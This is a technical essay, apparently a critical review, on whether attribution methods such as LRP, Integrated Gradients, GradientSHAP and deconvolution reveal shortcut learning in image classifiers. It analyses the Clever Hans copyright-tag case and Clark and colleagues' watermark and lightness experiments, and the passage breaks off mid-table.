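*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises many small patches of a photograph as statistics and feeds these to a linear model. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precisions of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. But the network's LRP maps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps concentrated on the lower left corner, where a copyright tag often appeared. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

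Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network's output or its map.

The case became a standard argument for attribution maps. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses it to show that explanations help people find "Clever Hans" predictors, which give the right answer for the wrong reason. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reading its trainer's reactions. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes another neural network trained on PASCAL VOC. Its LRP map did mark the tag, and the paper takes this as confirmation that this network relied on the tag too.

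Clark and colleagues dispute that last inference. A tag is usually light and sharp, so a map might highlight it whether or not the network had learned to associate it with horses. In the original case, the edited pictures settle whether the network had learned that association.

The original case also differs from the later experiment because the map that exposed the tag came from a classifier that was not a neural network. For that map's last step down to the pixels, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the flat rule, which ignores raw pixel values. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had done the same for this type of classifier in *Analyzing Classifiers*. For the neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP-alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the same values that Clark and colleagues later chose. The network ignored the tag, and its map correctly showed no response to it.

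### Three versions of the training data

Clark and colleagues started with 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They made three versions of the collection that differed only in where the watermark appeared:

| Setting | Dog pictures with watermark | Cat pictures with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 80% | 20% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% |
| No-watermark | 0% | 0% |

In the confounded setting, the watermark helps predict the class. In the balanced setting, it is equally common in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. In the no-watermark setting, none of the training images contain it.

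The watermark consists of a Q-shaped logo with a line of text, and it covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, about 12% of the picture. In one version of the experiment it always sits at the top centre, and in another its position varies. Clark and colleagues inverted each photograph, multiplied it by the grey values of the watermark, and inverted the result. For a pixel with the value $x$ and a watermark value $w$, this gives

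$$x' = 1 - w\,(1 - x).$$

Inside the logo and the text, $w$ is between 0.2 and 0.4. At $w = 0.2$, a black pixel becomes 0.8 and a mid-grey one becomes 0.9. Everywhere else $w$ is 1, which leaves the photograph unchanged.

Clark and colleagues divided the photographs into 6,720 for training, 1,440 for validation and 1,440 for testing. They made five such splits and trained five networks on each from different random starting weights, so every setting has 25 networks for each watermark placement. All the networks have the small architecture described in the first section, with batch normalisation after each convolution. Training ran for 100 passes through the data, and they kept the version of each network that did best on the validation photographs.

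The experiment used two copies of every test photograph for the attribution maps, one with the watermark and one without. Networks from all three settings received the same pairs. Any difference between a network's maps for the two copies must therefore come from the watermark, and any difference between networks' maps for the same copy must come from training. Captum computed the maps for deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and LRP-epsilon, and Zennit computed those for LRP-alpha-beta, all with default settings.

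### Relative importance on the watermark

To score each map, Clark and colleagues defined the *relative importance on the watermark* (RIW):

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the absolute attribution of pixel $i$, averaged over the three colours, $W$ is the set of watermark pixels, $D_w$ is the number of pixels in $W$ (1,983), and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture (16,384). An RIW of 1 means that watermark pixels have the same average attribution as the whole picture. At an RIW of 2, their average is twice as high, so they hold about 24% of all attribution on 12% of the area. The highest possible RIW is about 8.3, which occurs when all attribution falls on the watermark.

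The same formula applies to pictures without the watermark, where it measures the pixels that the watermark would have covered. It also applies to the two references that use no network, the Laplace filter and the raw image. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used nearly the same ratio to track how much relevance a game-playing network gave to the objects on its screen.

### How the networks used the watermark

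Clark and colleagues used the AUROC to check whether their networks had learned a shortcut. The AUROC is the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. They multiply it by 100, so guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. With the watermark in a fixed position, the confounded networks scored 92.3 on confounded test data but only 79.0 on balanced data.

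For comparison, a classifier that looked at nothing except the watermark would score 80 on the confounded data and 50 on the balanced data. The confounded networks thus used the watermark but also recognised animals. The results for watermarks in varying positions show the same thing in more detail:

| Trained on | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
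| Confounded data | 91.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| Balanced data | 88.0 | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| Data without watermarks | 83.6 | 85.0 | 89.7 |

The confounded networks score only about three points lower than the no-watermark networks on clean pictures, so watermarks on the wrong animal cause most of their drop in score on balanced data. The balanced networks score about the same on every test set, so the watermark hardly affects them.

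The last row shows that networks trained without watermarks scored lower on pictures that had one. This was also true in the fixed position, where their score fell from 89.8 on clean pictures to 84.7 on the confounded set. This matters for the argument about attribution because the watermark affected the networks' output even though they had learned nothing about it.

### Scores on the watermark

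The table gives the mean RIW for cat pictures with a fixed-position watermark, followed in brackets by the mean for the same pictures without it.

| | Confounded | Balanced | No-watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 (1.06) | 1.36 (1.08) | 1.82 (1.24) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 (1.11) | 1.72 (1.03) | 2.44 (1.17) |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 (1.10) | 1.70 (1.03) | 2.38 (1.16) |
| LRP-epsilon | 1.97 (1.17) | 1.76 (1.08) | 2.32 (1.19) |
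| LRP-alpha-beta | 2.11 (1.01) | 1.77 (0.99) | 3.18 (1.13) |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 (1.07) | 1.79 (1.07) | 1.79 (1.07) |
| Raw image | 1.40 (0.97) | 1.40 (0.97) | 1.40 (0.97) |

The two references have the same values in every column because they don't depend on training. For dog pictures with the watermark, the means are 1% to 12% lower.

All five methods highlight the watermark in all three settings. The no-watermark networks, which never saw it in training, have the highest scores, so a user who took a strongly highlighted watermark as the sign of a shortcut would suspect them first. The confounded networks score higher than the balanced ones, but the difference is small for most methods and nearly zero for deconvolution on cat pictures.

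Clark and colleagues summarise these differences with $R^2$, the share of the variation in RIW that a factor accounts for. The first column of numbers compares pictures with and without the watermark, and the other two compare networks trained in different settings.

| | Watermark present or absent, all settings | Confounded or balanced training | Balanced or no-watermark training |
|---|---|---|---|
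| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 33% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 13% |
| GradientSHAP | 63% | 2% | 13% |
| LRP-epsilon | 67% | 3% | 10% |
| LRP-alpha-beta | 54% | 3% | 17% |
| Laplace filter | 39% | – | – |
| Raw image | 51% | – | – |

When only two of the three settings are compared, the presence of the watermark accounts for between 42% and 72%, depending on the method and the pair. The central finding is that the difference a search for shortcuts is supposed to detect accounts for much less, only 2% to 3%.

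That contrast arises partly because Clark and colleagues pooled pictures with and without the watermark. Half of the test pictures have no watermark, and whether training was confounded or balanced makes little difference to their scores. The large gap in scores between pictures with and without the watermark also adds to the total variation, which reduces the share explained by training. In a rough recalculation from the published means and standard errors, using only watermarked pictures, confounded versus balanced training explains about 10% of the variation for deconvolution, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, 15% for LRP-epsilon, and 19% for LRP-alpha-beta. The same calculation for the pooled pictures reproduces the published 2% and 3%. The maps, especially those from LRP-alpha-beta, therefore contain more information about the shortcut than the published figures suggest.

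That information would be hard to use in practice, though, because someone debugging a network has no balanced network to compare it with. An RIW of 2.1 from LRP-alpha-beta could indicate a shortcut, but a network trained without the watermark would probably score higher.

The watermark is also clearly visible, for every method and training setting, in the pattern that accounts for most of the variation across the maps of watermarked pictures. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because the watermark covers the same pixels in every picture while the animals appear in different places, so a search for shared patterns is bound to favour the watermark.

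### Five hypotheses about high scores

Clark and colleagues set out five explanations for why a feature gets a high score. Taken one at a time, they lead to different expectations for watermarked pictures:

| High scores go to features that are | Expected RIW |
|---|---|
| Informative about the label | High in the confounded setting only |
| Suppressors | High in the confounded and balanced settings |
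| New to the network at test time | High in the no-watermark setting only |
| Salient in the picture | High in all three settings |
| Special in some way the experiment doesn't control | No definite prediction |

The suppressor explanation also covers the confounded setting, because methods that mark suppressors mark informative features too. Only the salience explanation predicts the experiment's results, and Clark and colleagues conclude that salience is the main driver of the scores. They also point out that the scores on the watermark resemble those from the Laplace filter or even the raw image, and that several methods reverse their behaviour when the colour code is reversed. They argue that if a watermark in a fixed position is informative, methods should mark that position even when the watermark is missing, because its absence then indicates a cat. But the RIW for pictures without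 the watermark stays close to 1.

The argument from absence is weaker than the others because most of these methods have trouble attributing relevance to an absence, even when the network relies on it. In a ReLU network, a detector that finds no watermark outputs 0. LRP gives no relevance to a unit that outputs 0, and gradients through an inactive ReLU are also 0.

A larger difficulty for salience is that the high scores could have a different cause in each group of networks. The watermark was informative for the confounded networks, possibly a suppressor for the balanced ones, and new to the no-watermark ones. Salience explains the results with a single cause, which is a point in its favour, but so does the much more ordinary explanation that the watermark influenced the output of every network and the maps recorded that influence.

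### Whether the marks could be faithful

A map is *faithful* if its scores reflect what affects the model's output. Adding the watermark lowered the no-watermark networks' AUROC on the confounded test set by about five points. The watermark therefore affected their output, so maps that highlighted it are poor examples of false alarms.

The order of the settings also fits this reading. For all five methods, the watermark scores highest in the no-watermark networks, which it disrupts, then in the confounded networks, which use it, and lowest in the balanced networks, which it hardly disturbs. If the maps reflected only salience, the three columns of the RIW table would be the same, as they are for the Laplace filter. Under LRP-alpha-beta, the score on identical cat pictures falls from 3.18 for networks trained without watermarks to 1.77 for those trained with balanced watermarks. A change of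 this size is hard to reconcile with Clark and colleagues' description of the maps as largely independent of the model, though they concede elsewhere that informativeness and novelty may contribute.

However, the watermark still scores 1.4 to 1.8 times the average on cat pictures in the balanced networks, although it barely affects how well they rank cats and dogs. AUROC is a coarse measure of influence because it depends only on the ranking of pictures. A direct test would measure how far the watermark moves the output for each pair of test pictures, then check whether the watermark's scores are higher where the output moves more. The paired pictures from Clark and colleagues would suit this test well.

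Absolute values make the balanced result harder to interpret. Suppose a watermark adds the same amount $h$ to both pixels of the edge unit from the earlier sections, so the input is $(0.6 + h,\, h)$ and the output stays at 0.6. Gradient times input gives $(0.7, -0.1)$ for $h = 0.1$ and $(1.0, -0.4)$ for $h = 0.4$. The signed scores add up to 0.6 in both cases, but the absolute scores add up to 0.8 and 1.4. RIW uses absolute scores, so it can rise with the brightness of a watermark whose effects cancel exactly. A balanced network that had learned to cancel the watermark might produce this pattern. Adding up the signed scores would help distinguish it from a network that the watermark pushed towards "dog".

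Other results from Lapuschkin and colleagues also suggest that LRP maps can depend on what a network has learned. They saved a network at 200 stages as it learned the video game Breakout, in which a player breaks through a wall with a ball, and computed maps for the same recorded frames at each stage. Relevance increased first on the ball, then on the paddle, and later on the gap that skilled players open at the side of the wall to get the ball behind it. Because the frames stayed the same, their salience can't explain the shift. But the last step, which assigns relevance to the pixels, used a rule that ignores pixel values, so the result may not apply to the versions of LRP that Clark and colleagues tested.

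In another case, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the maps to find a flaw in their PASCAL VOC network. The software padded photographs to make them square, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to use this padding, and changing it strongly affected the output. The maps came from LRP-alpha-beta, and plain sky has no edges for it to highlight. Neither example shows that maps are reliable in general, but together they count against the idea that salience always determines what the maps highlight.

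### Suppressors and the demand for association

Clark and colleagues reply to the argument from faithfulness by saying that faithfulness is the wrong standard for finding shortcuts. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue this at length in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. The two papers share several authors, including Clark and Haufe, so the second isn't independent support for the first.

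Haufe and colleagues give the name *statistical association property* to the requirement that important features be associated with the label. They consider it necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient, and methods that mark suppressors violate it. Their simplest example works like the haze in the first section. $Y$ is the label, and $X_2$ is independent of it:

$$X_1 = Y - X_2.$$

The best model, $X_1 + X_2$, recovers $Y$ exactly. Suppose $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 3$. Then $X_1 = -2$, and the model outputs 1. If someone sets $X_2$ to 0 to test its importance, the output becomes −2, which has the wrong sign.

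A second example has noise that the model can only partly remove. Here $Z$ is the label, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$X_1 = Z + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2.$$

The noise terms $H_1$ and $H_2$ have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The best linear model subtracts some of $X_2$ from $X_1$, with weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

If the variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01, so the uninformative feature gets slightly more weight than the informative one. Any method that reports the weights of a linear model will therefore highlight the uninformative feature. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients and SHAP among the methods that give importance to suppressors.

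Suppressors also occur outside toy examples. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. In photographs, lighting or weather could also be suppressors.

These examples also show a problem with the common faithfulness test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first. Bach, Montavon and colleagues validated their maps with a version that disturbs regions of a photograph, and the prediction score fell more steeply when regions were disturbed in order of relevance than in random order. But removing $X_2$ in either example also worsens the model's predictions, so this kind of test gives a method a better score for marking a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), also from this group, presents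 the two-feature problem as a counterexample to the assumption that faithfulness can stand in for correctness.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is a mistake, since a map meant to explain the output should still mark $X_2$. The examples do show that a feature the model responds to need not predict the label, though many users assume it does. Clark and colleagues warn that someone who sees a marked watermark in a balanced network may try to "correct" the network and make it worse, since using the watermark to cancel the watermark's own effect does no harm. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the same risk for a doctor, who may distrust a sound model because it gives high importance to something unrelated to the disease.

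*Scrutinizing XAI* says that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary between fields. The watermark experiment doesn't show how often suppression occurs either. Suppression may explain some of the watermark's scores in the balanced networks, but it can't be the main cause across all three settings. The scores are highest for the no-watermark networks, which can't have learned to suppress a watermark they had never seen.

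A shortcut requires an association in the training data and a network that uses it. Both can be tested without an attribution map, the first by counting how often the watermark appears with each class and the second by editing the watermark in or out of pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both for the copyright tag. They used their map to find where to look, and it was useful for that even if it would also have highlighted some harmless tags.

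### One small network and an uncontrolled animal

In each setting, Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks with the same architecture from scratch on a few thousand pictures. The neural network that ignored the copyright tag had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and Lapuschkin and colleagues say this made its filters insensitive to such incidental features. A larger or pretrained network might therefore give a harmless watermark less weight, and its maps might highlight the watermark less.

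Clark and colleagues answer that their aim was to test attribution methods, and that the architecture is standard and similar to those in the studies they question. They also defend the default settings, arguing that tuning a method until it marks the right region requires knowing that region in advance, which users rarely do, and could prevent the method from revealing anything unexpected. Using the defaults is reasonable for a test of common practice, but it doesn't show how other settings of the two LRP rules would have scored.

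Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that they controlled the watermark but not the animals. RIW compares the watermark with the average pixel, and much of a typical photograph is background. A cat's face might score three times the average in the same map, and the RIW would not show it. They note that a region with two or three times the average score would still be noticeable to anyone inspecting the map. A watermark score that high is enough to show that a user could be misled, but not that the watermark scores higher than the animal.

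### Brightness and edges in the same watermark

The watermark raises the RIW of both the raw image and the Laplace filter, so none of these results distinguishes sensitivity to raw values from sensitivity to edges.

The blending formula shows how closely the two effects are linked. The watermark raises a pixel's value by

$$x' - x = (1 - w)(1 - x).$$

On an even patch, the pixel just outside the watermark keeps the value $x$, so the step at the border equals the amount by which the watermark brightens the patch. For $w = 0.2$, both are 0.56 on a dark patch with $x = 0.3$ and 0.08 on a bright patch with $x = 0.9$. Darker photographs would strengthen both the watermark's brightness and its outline, and lighter ones would weaken both.

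## Reversing the colour encoding and changing the lightness

Clark and colleagues repeated the watermark experiment with inverted colours to separate sensitivity to raw values from sensitivity to edges. They report the results but don't derive predictions for them. The predictions below follow from the formulas in the earlier sections and make the results easier to judge.

### Predictions for inverted colours

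Let $u = 1 - x$ be a pixel's inverted value. As the first section showed, every network has an exact counterpart for inverted colours, whose units all have the same values as before, except perhaps near the image margin. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$, the counterpart's derivative with respect to $u_i$ is $-g_i$. For the five methods, this means the following:

- Deconvolution gives every pixel the same score with the opposite sign, so the absolute maps are identical.
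- LRP-epsilon multiplies the derivative by $1 - x_i$ instead of $x_i$. The absolute score changes by the factor $(1 - x_i)/x_i$, which is 1 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.18 for a light one at 0.85.
- Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP also multiply by $1 - x_i$, but their averaged gradient changes as well, because the all-zero baseline is now a white image. They give the scores, apart from the sign of both factors, that the original network would get from a white baseline.
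- LRP-alpha-beta starts its last step with the same relevance in every first-layer unit. A unit can pass this relevance only to its 27 inputs (3 by 3 pixels in three colours) and its bias. Inversion changes the division among these, which can move relevance by a pixel or two but not from the logo to the animal.

For the edge unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and the pixels $(0.9, 0.3)$, inversion lowers the sum of the two pixels' absolute scores from 1.2 to 0.8 under LRP-epsilon, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. The sum stays at 1.8 under LRP-alpha-beta and at 2 under deconvolution.

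The watermark makes the difference much larger. With inverted colours, the blending formula from the previous section becomes very simple:

$$u_{\text{watermarked}} = w\,u.$$

The watermark multiplies every value it covers by a number between 0.2 and 0.4, which shrinks the difference between two covered pixels by the same factor in either encoding. So the watermark adds strong edges along its outline but weakens the texture underneath. The table gives the absolute total for the edge unit at three places, with $w = 0.3$.

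| Pixel pair in standard colours | LRP-epsilon, standard | LRP-epsilon, inverted | LRP-alpha-beta, both encodings | Deconvolution, both encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture without watermark: (0.6, 0.4) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Same texture under the watermark: (0.88, 0.82) | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 2 |
| Border of the watermark: (0.85, 0.5) | 1.35 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 2 |

Under LRP-epsilon, the covered texture scores higher in standard colours, even though the watermark makes it fainter, and lower in inverted colours. Under LRP-alpha-beta, the score falls inside the watermark and rises at its border in both encodings. Because the watermark consists of a logo and thin lettering, many of its pixels are close to a border, so its average score can still rise. Deconvolution scores are constant here only because the example has no pooling. In a real network, the pooling positions would favour the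 border over the texture.

### How far the watermark's score should fall

The published scores for standard colours allow a rough estimate of how far the LRP-epsilon score falls when the colours are inverted. The estimate assumes that pixels on the watermark have an average value of 0.85 and the others 0.57, which fits the blending formula and gives the raw image an RIW of 1.41, close to the published 1.40. It also assumes that, within each of the two areas, gradients are equally steep for brighter and darker pixels. The published LRP-epsilon score then determines how much steeper the gradients are on the watermark than elsewhere, and multiplying the same gradients by the inverted values (0.15 and 0.43) gives the new score.

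| Watermarked cat pictures | RIW, standard colours (published) | Gradient on the watermark relative to elsewhere (estimate) | RIW, inverted colours (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon, confounded | 1.97 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| LRP-epsilon, balanced | 1.76 | 1.3 | 0.49 |
| LRP-epsilon, no-watermark | 2.32 | 1.9 | 0.69 |
| Raw image | 1.40 | – | 0.38 |

Pictures without the watermark scored between 1.08 and 1.19 under LRP-epsilon in standard colours. If they score about the same in inverted colours, the watermark should clearly lower the RIW in all three settings, and least in the no-watermark setting. The third column also shows that the RIW can fall this much even when a method doesn't ignore edges. The gradients in this estimate are 30% to 90% steeper on the watermark than elsewhere, but the low pixel values have a larger effect.

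### Results with inverted colours

The table shows the direction in which the fixed-position watermark shifted the RIW, as Clark and colleagues describe it in their results.

| | Confounded | Balanced | No-watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | Up | Up | Up |
| LRP-alpha-beta | Up | Up | Up |
| Integrated Gradients | Down | Down | No visible shift |
| GradientSHAP | Down | Down | Down |
| LRP-epsilon | Down | Down | Down |
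| Laplace filter | Up | Up | Up |
| Raw image | Down | Down | Down |

The directions match the predictions in 14 of the 15 cases that involve a network. I would not infer much more than directions from this experiment, because Clark and colleagues publish the inverted scores only as histograms and describe them by eye. They give no means, and no $R^2$ values like those for standard colours. So the estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 for LRP-epsilon remain untested, as does the much more precise prediction that deconvolution should have the same RIW in both encodings.

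Integrated Gradients in the no-watermark setting is the exception. The same rough calculation gives it an RIW of about 0.74. For the score to stay near 1, the averaged gradients would have to be about three times as steep on the watermark as elsewhere, compared with twice as steep in standard colours. This is possible because the path now fades to white instead of black, and different units may be active along it. GradientSHAP's score does fall in this setting, but its sampling is rougher, so the Integrated Gradients result deserves more weight. That result suggests that when a structure is unusual for a network, the gradients can be steep enough to make up for low pixel values.

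### The conflict over LRP-alpha-beta

Clark and colleagues are inconsistent about LRP-alpha-beta. In the results, they report that the watermark raises the method's RIW in all three settings, and in the histogram caption they say the method behaves in the opposite way to LRP-epsilon in every setting. In the discussion, they mention the rise only for the confounded and no-watermark settings, but report a rise in all three for deconvolution.

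A weak effect would be least surprising in the balanced setting. In standard colours, the watermark raised the LRP-alpha-beta score for cat pictures by 0.79 in the balanced networks, compared with 1.10 in the confounded ones and 2.05 in the no-watermark ones. Nothing in the formula explains why the direction would reverse in the balanced setting alone. Most likely the score does rise there, but by an amount small enough to overlook in a histogram, though confirming this would require the underlying numbers.

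### Retrained networks

The derivation above assumes exact counterparts, whereas Clark and colleagues trained new networks for the inverted colours. The new networks probably work like exact counterparts, because batch normalisation subtracts each filter's average output during training, which removes any constant that inversion adds. A network that starts with first-layer weights $v$ and trains on inverted pictures therefore goes through the same steps as one that starts with $-v$ and trains on the original pictures.

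This argument requires the normalisation to come directly after the convolution and before the ReLU, as is usual, and again leaves out the image margin. Random starting weights are normally as likely to be $-v$ as $v$, so the two groups of 25 networks should differ no more than two groups with different random seeds.

Across the nine combinations of training and test data, the AUROC differs between the two encodings by at most 0.8 points. The confounded networks, for example, score 92.3 and 92.2 on confounded data and 79.0 and 78.2 on balanced data. They evidently learned the same shortcut to the same degree, but the LRP-epsilon scores on the watermark moved in opposite directions. Someone looking for the shortcut with LRP-epsilon would see it in one encoding and miss it in the other. This is the most damaging result for the gradient-based methods, whether a map is meant to show informative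 features or to explain the output.

The two Integrated Gradients maps differ because one compares the photograph with a black image and the other with a white one, and a light watermark differs much more from black than from white. One could defend the method on this basis, but a user who accepts the default baseline of 0 hasn't chosen between these comparisons, and LRP-epsilon doesn't use a baseline.

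### Why the rise doesn't prove sensitivity to edges

Clark and colleagues conclude that deconvolution and LRP-alpha-beta respond more to sharp edges and other salient structures than to raw pixel values. The claim about raw pixel values is well supported, but the claim about edges and salient structures needs more evidence, because the scores could also come from units that detect brightness.

This point, made earlier about deconvolution, also applies to LRP-alpha-beta. The example here uses the brightness unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and two even patches, one bright and one dark. For inverted colours, the equivalent unit is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - u_1 - u_2)$. The table gives the absolute total of the two pixel scores, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$.

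| | Bright patch (0.9, 0.9) | Dark patch (0.2, 0.2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon, standard | 1.8 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| LRP-epsilon, inverted | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.125 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, standard | 3.6 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, inverted | 1.8 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

In standard colours, both pixels raise the sum and share twice the unit's relevance. In inverted colours, both lower the sum and share $-1$ times that relevance, while the bias receives the positive share. The LRP-alpha-beta scores halve in size in both patches, so a bright patch's scores are still 4.5 times as large as a dark patch's. The example contains no edges. In a network full of brightness detectors, LRP-alpha-beta would mark a light watermark in both encodings, just as it would with edge detectors.

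Clark and colleagues infer from the inverted colours that high attribution goes along with raw intensity more than with local contrast. Three of their five methods fit this, but all three multiply a gradient by the pixel value. The experiment therefore compares one family of formulas with two others, so a count of three methods against two is weak evidence about attribution methods in general.

### A dark watermark, a grey baseline and the plain gradient

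Three further tests would separate these explanations, and Clark and colleagues ran none of them.

A dark watermark would show whether deconvolution and LRP-alpha-beta follow edges or brightness detectors. Multiplying the standard values by $w$ produces a dark watermark with the same shape. Edge detectors respond to its outline much as they do to a light watermark's, whereas brightness detectors respond less inside it. If the scores stayed high, that would be good evidence that the methods follow edges. The test would also be cleaner than inversion in one respect, because inversion changes the pixel values of the whole photograph, and so both the numerator and the denominator of the RIW fraction, while a dark watermark leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The networks trained without watermarks could be tested this way without retraining.

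For Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, a mid-grey baseline would test the explanation directly. Mid-grey is 0.5 in both encodings, so the baseline remains the same picture and exact counterparts get the same scores. For the pixels $(0.9, 0.3)$, the edge unit gets the scores $(0.4, 0.2)$ either way. If the watermark's RIW still fell after inversion, the baseline couldn't be the cause.

The plain gradient, without multiplication by the pixel value, would show how much of each map comes from the network. Measuring its RIW would replace the rough estimates of 1.3 to 1.9 above and show whether the gradients under LRP-epsilon concentrate on the watermark.

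### The lightness study

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of entire pictures. They took 30,000 photographs from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a public collection with labelled objects. Half showed animals and half showed vehicles, and none showed both. The pictures measured 224 by 224 pixels, and the networks had to tell the two classes apart.

Instead of red, green and blue, each pixel had a value for hue, lightness and saturation. Hue is the position on the colour circle, and saturation is the strength of the colour. Clark and colleagues scaled all three to lie between 0 and 1. They then reassigned the lightness values in each picture so that the values followed a chosen distribution while the lightest pixels remained the lightest. They used three Beta distributions, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

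| Version | Distribution of lightness | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkened | Beta(2, 4) | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Normalised | Beta(3, 3) | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Brightened | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The spread of values is almost the same in all three versions, and the darkened and brightened distributions are mirror images. The manipulation therefore changes lightness a great deal but overall contrast very little.

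The training data again came in three settings:

| Setting | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 50% darkened, 50% normalised | 50% brightened, 50% normalised |
| Balanced | 25% darkened, 25% brightened, 50% normalised | 25% darkened, 25% brightened, 50% normalised |
| Baseline | All normalised | All normalised |

In the confounded setting, dark pictures always show animals and bright ones always show vehicles, while normal lightness does not indicate the class. A classifier that used lightness alone would have an AUROC of 87.5 on the confounded data and 50 on the balanced data. The confounded networks scored 96.8 on the confounded data but only 64.3 on the balanced data and 87.0 on the baseline data. Their drop from the confounded to the balanced data was over 32 points, compared with 13 in the watermark experiment. The balanced networks scored about 89 on every test set, and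 the baseline networks scored between 87.5 and 89.8.

To measure how much of a map belongs to lightness, Clark and colleagues defined the *relative importance on lightness* (RIL):

$$\mathrm{RIL} = \frac{\sum_i |a_i^L|}{\sum_i \frac{1}{3}\big(|a_i^H| + |a_i^L| + |a_i^S|\big)}.$$

Here $a_i^H$, $a_i^L$ and $a_i^S$ are the scores of pixel $i$ for hue, lightness and saturation. An RIL of 1 means lightness gets an average share, and the maximum is 3. If the raw image serves as its own map, the RIL depends only on the image's average hue, lightness and saturation. For example, if hue and saturation both average 0.3, the RIL would be 1.07 for a darkened picture, 1.36 for a normalised one and 1.58 for a brightened one.

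### Which methods follow lightness

Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, LRP-epsilon and LRP-alpha-beta all behaved like the raw image. In every training setting, brightened pictures had a higher RIL than normalised ones, and darkened pictures a lower one. Only deconvolution differed, with an RIL that showed no visible dependence on lightness in the balanced and baseline networks.

In the confounded networks' training data, low lightness indicated "animal" as reliably as high lightness indicated "vehicle", and both were equally common. A map of what the network used should therefore give lightness a similar share in dark and bright pictures. Four of the methods gave it a smaller share in dark pictures than in normal ones, where lightness carried no information. A user who checked a few dark animal pictures for this shortcut could easily conclude that the network hardly used lightness.

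Deconvolution came closer to the pattern an informative feature should produce. In the confounded networks, its RIL was slightly higher for both darkened and brightened pictures than for normalised ones. This is surprising for a method whose maps barely change with the class. The formula doesn't explain it well, since the photograph affects deconvolution only through the pooling positions, and there is no obvious reason why these would favour lightness in dark or bright pictures. Clark and colleagues call the difference small but significant, though they describe statistical tests only for the watermark experiment. One small effect in one set of histograms is not enough evidence to recommend deconvolution for finding shortcuts.

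Training did affect the other methods somewhat. RIL differed more between dark, normal and bright pictures in the confounded networks than in the others, most clearly under LRP-alpha-beta. Every network received the same test pictures, so the pictures' lightness can't explain the difference between networks.

The hue channel makes the RIL of any single picture hard to interpret, because hue is measured around a circle that starts and ends at red. Two almost identical reds can therefore have hue values near 0 and near 1. Any method that multiplies by the pixel value gives the hue of the first red a score near 0 and may give the second a high one. In a raw image with a lightness of 0.5 and a saturation of 0.3 throughout, the RIL would be 1.88 for a hue of 0 and 0.84 for a hue of 0.99, though the two pictures would look almost the same. This doesn't undermine the comparison between dark and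 bright versions, because each picture keeps its hue values while its lightness changes.

### Why LRP-alpha-beta follows values between channels

LRP-alpha-beta responds differently from LRP-epsilon to colour inversion, but similarly to changes in lightness. These results are compatible because the RIW compares different places in a picture, while the RIL compares different channels at the same places.

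A pixel's total relevance depends mostly on the first-layer units it feeds into. Because its hue, lightness and saturation all feed into the same units, the first-layer rule determines how that relevance is divided among the three channels. LRP-alpha-beta divides it in proportion to the weighted input values, handling positive and negative contributions separately.

Both effects appear in an edge unit that adds up the hue, lightness and saturation of one pixel and subtracts those of its neighbour. All hue and saturation values are 0.3. The lightness values are 0.9 and 0.6 in the bright pair of pixels, and 0.4 and 0.1 in the dark pair. The unit outputs 0.3 for both pairs.

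| | Bright pair: total per pixel | Bright pair: RIL | Dark pair: total per pixel | Dark pair: RIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | 1.5 and 1.2 | 1.67 | 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.88 |
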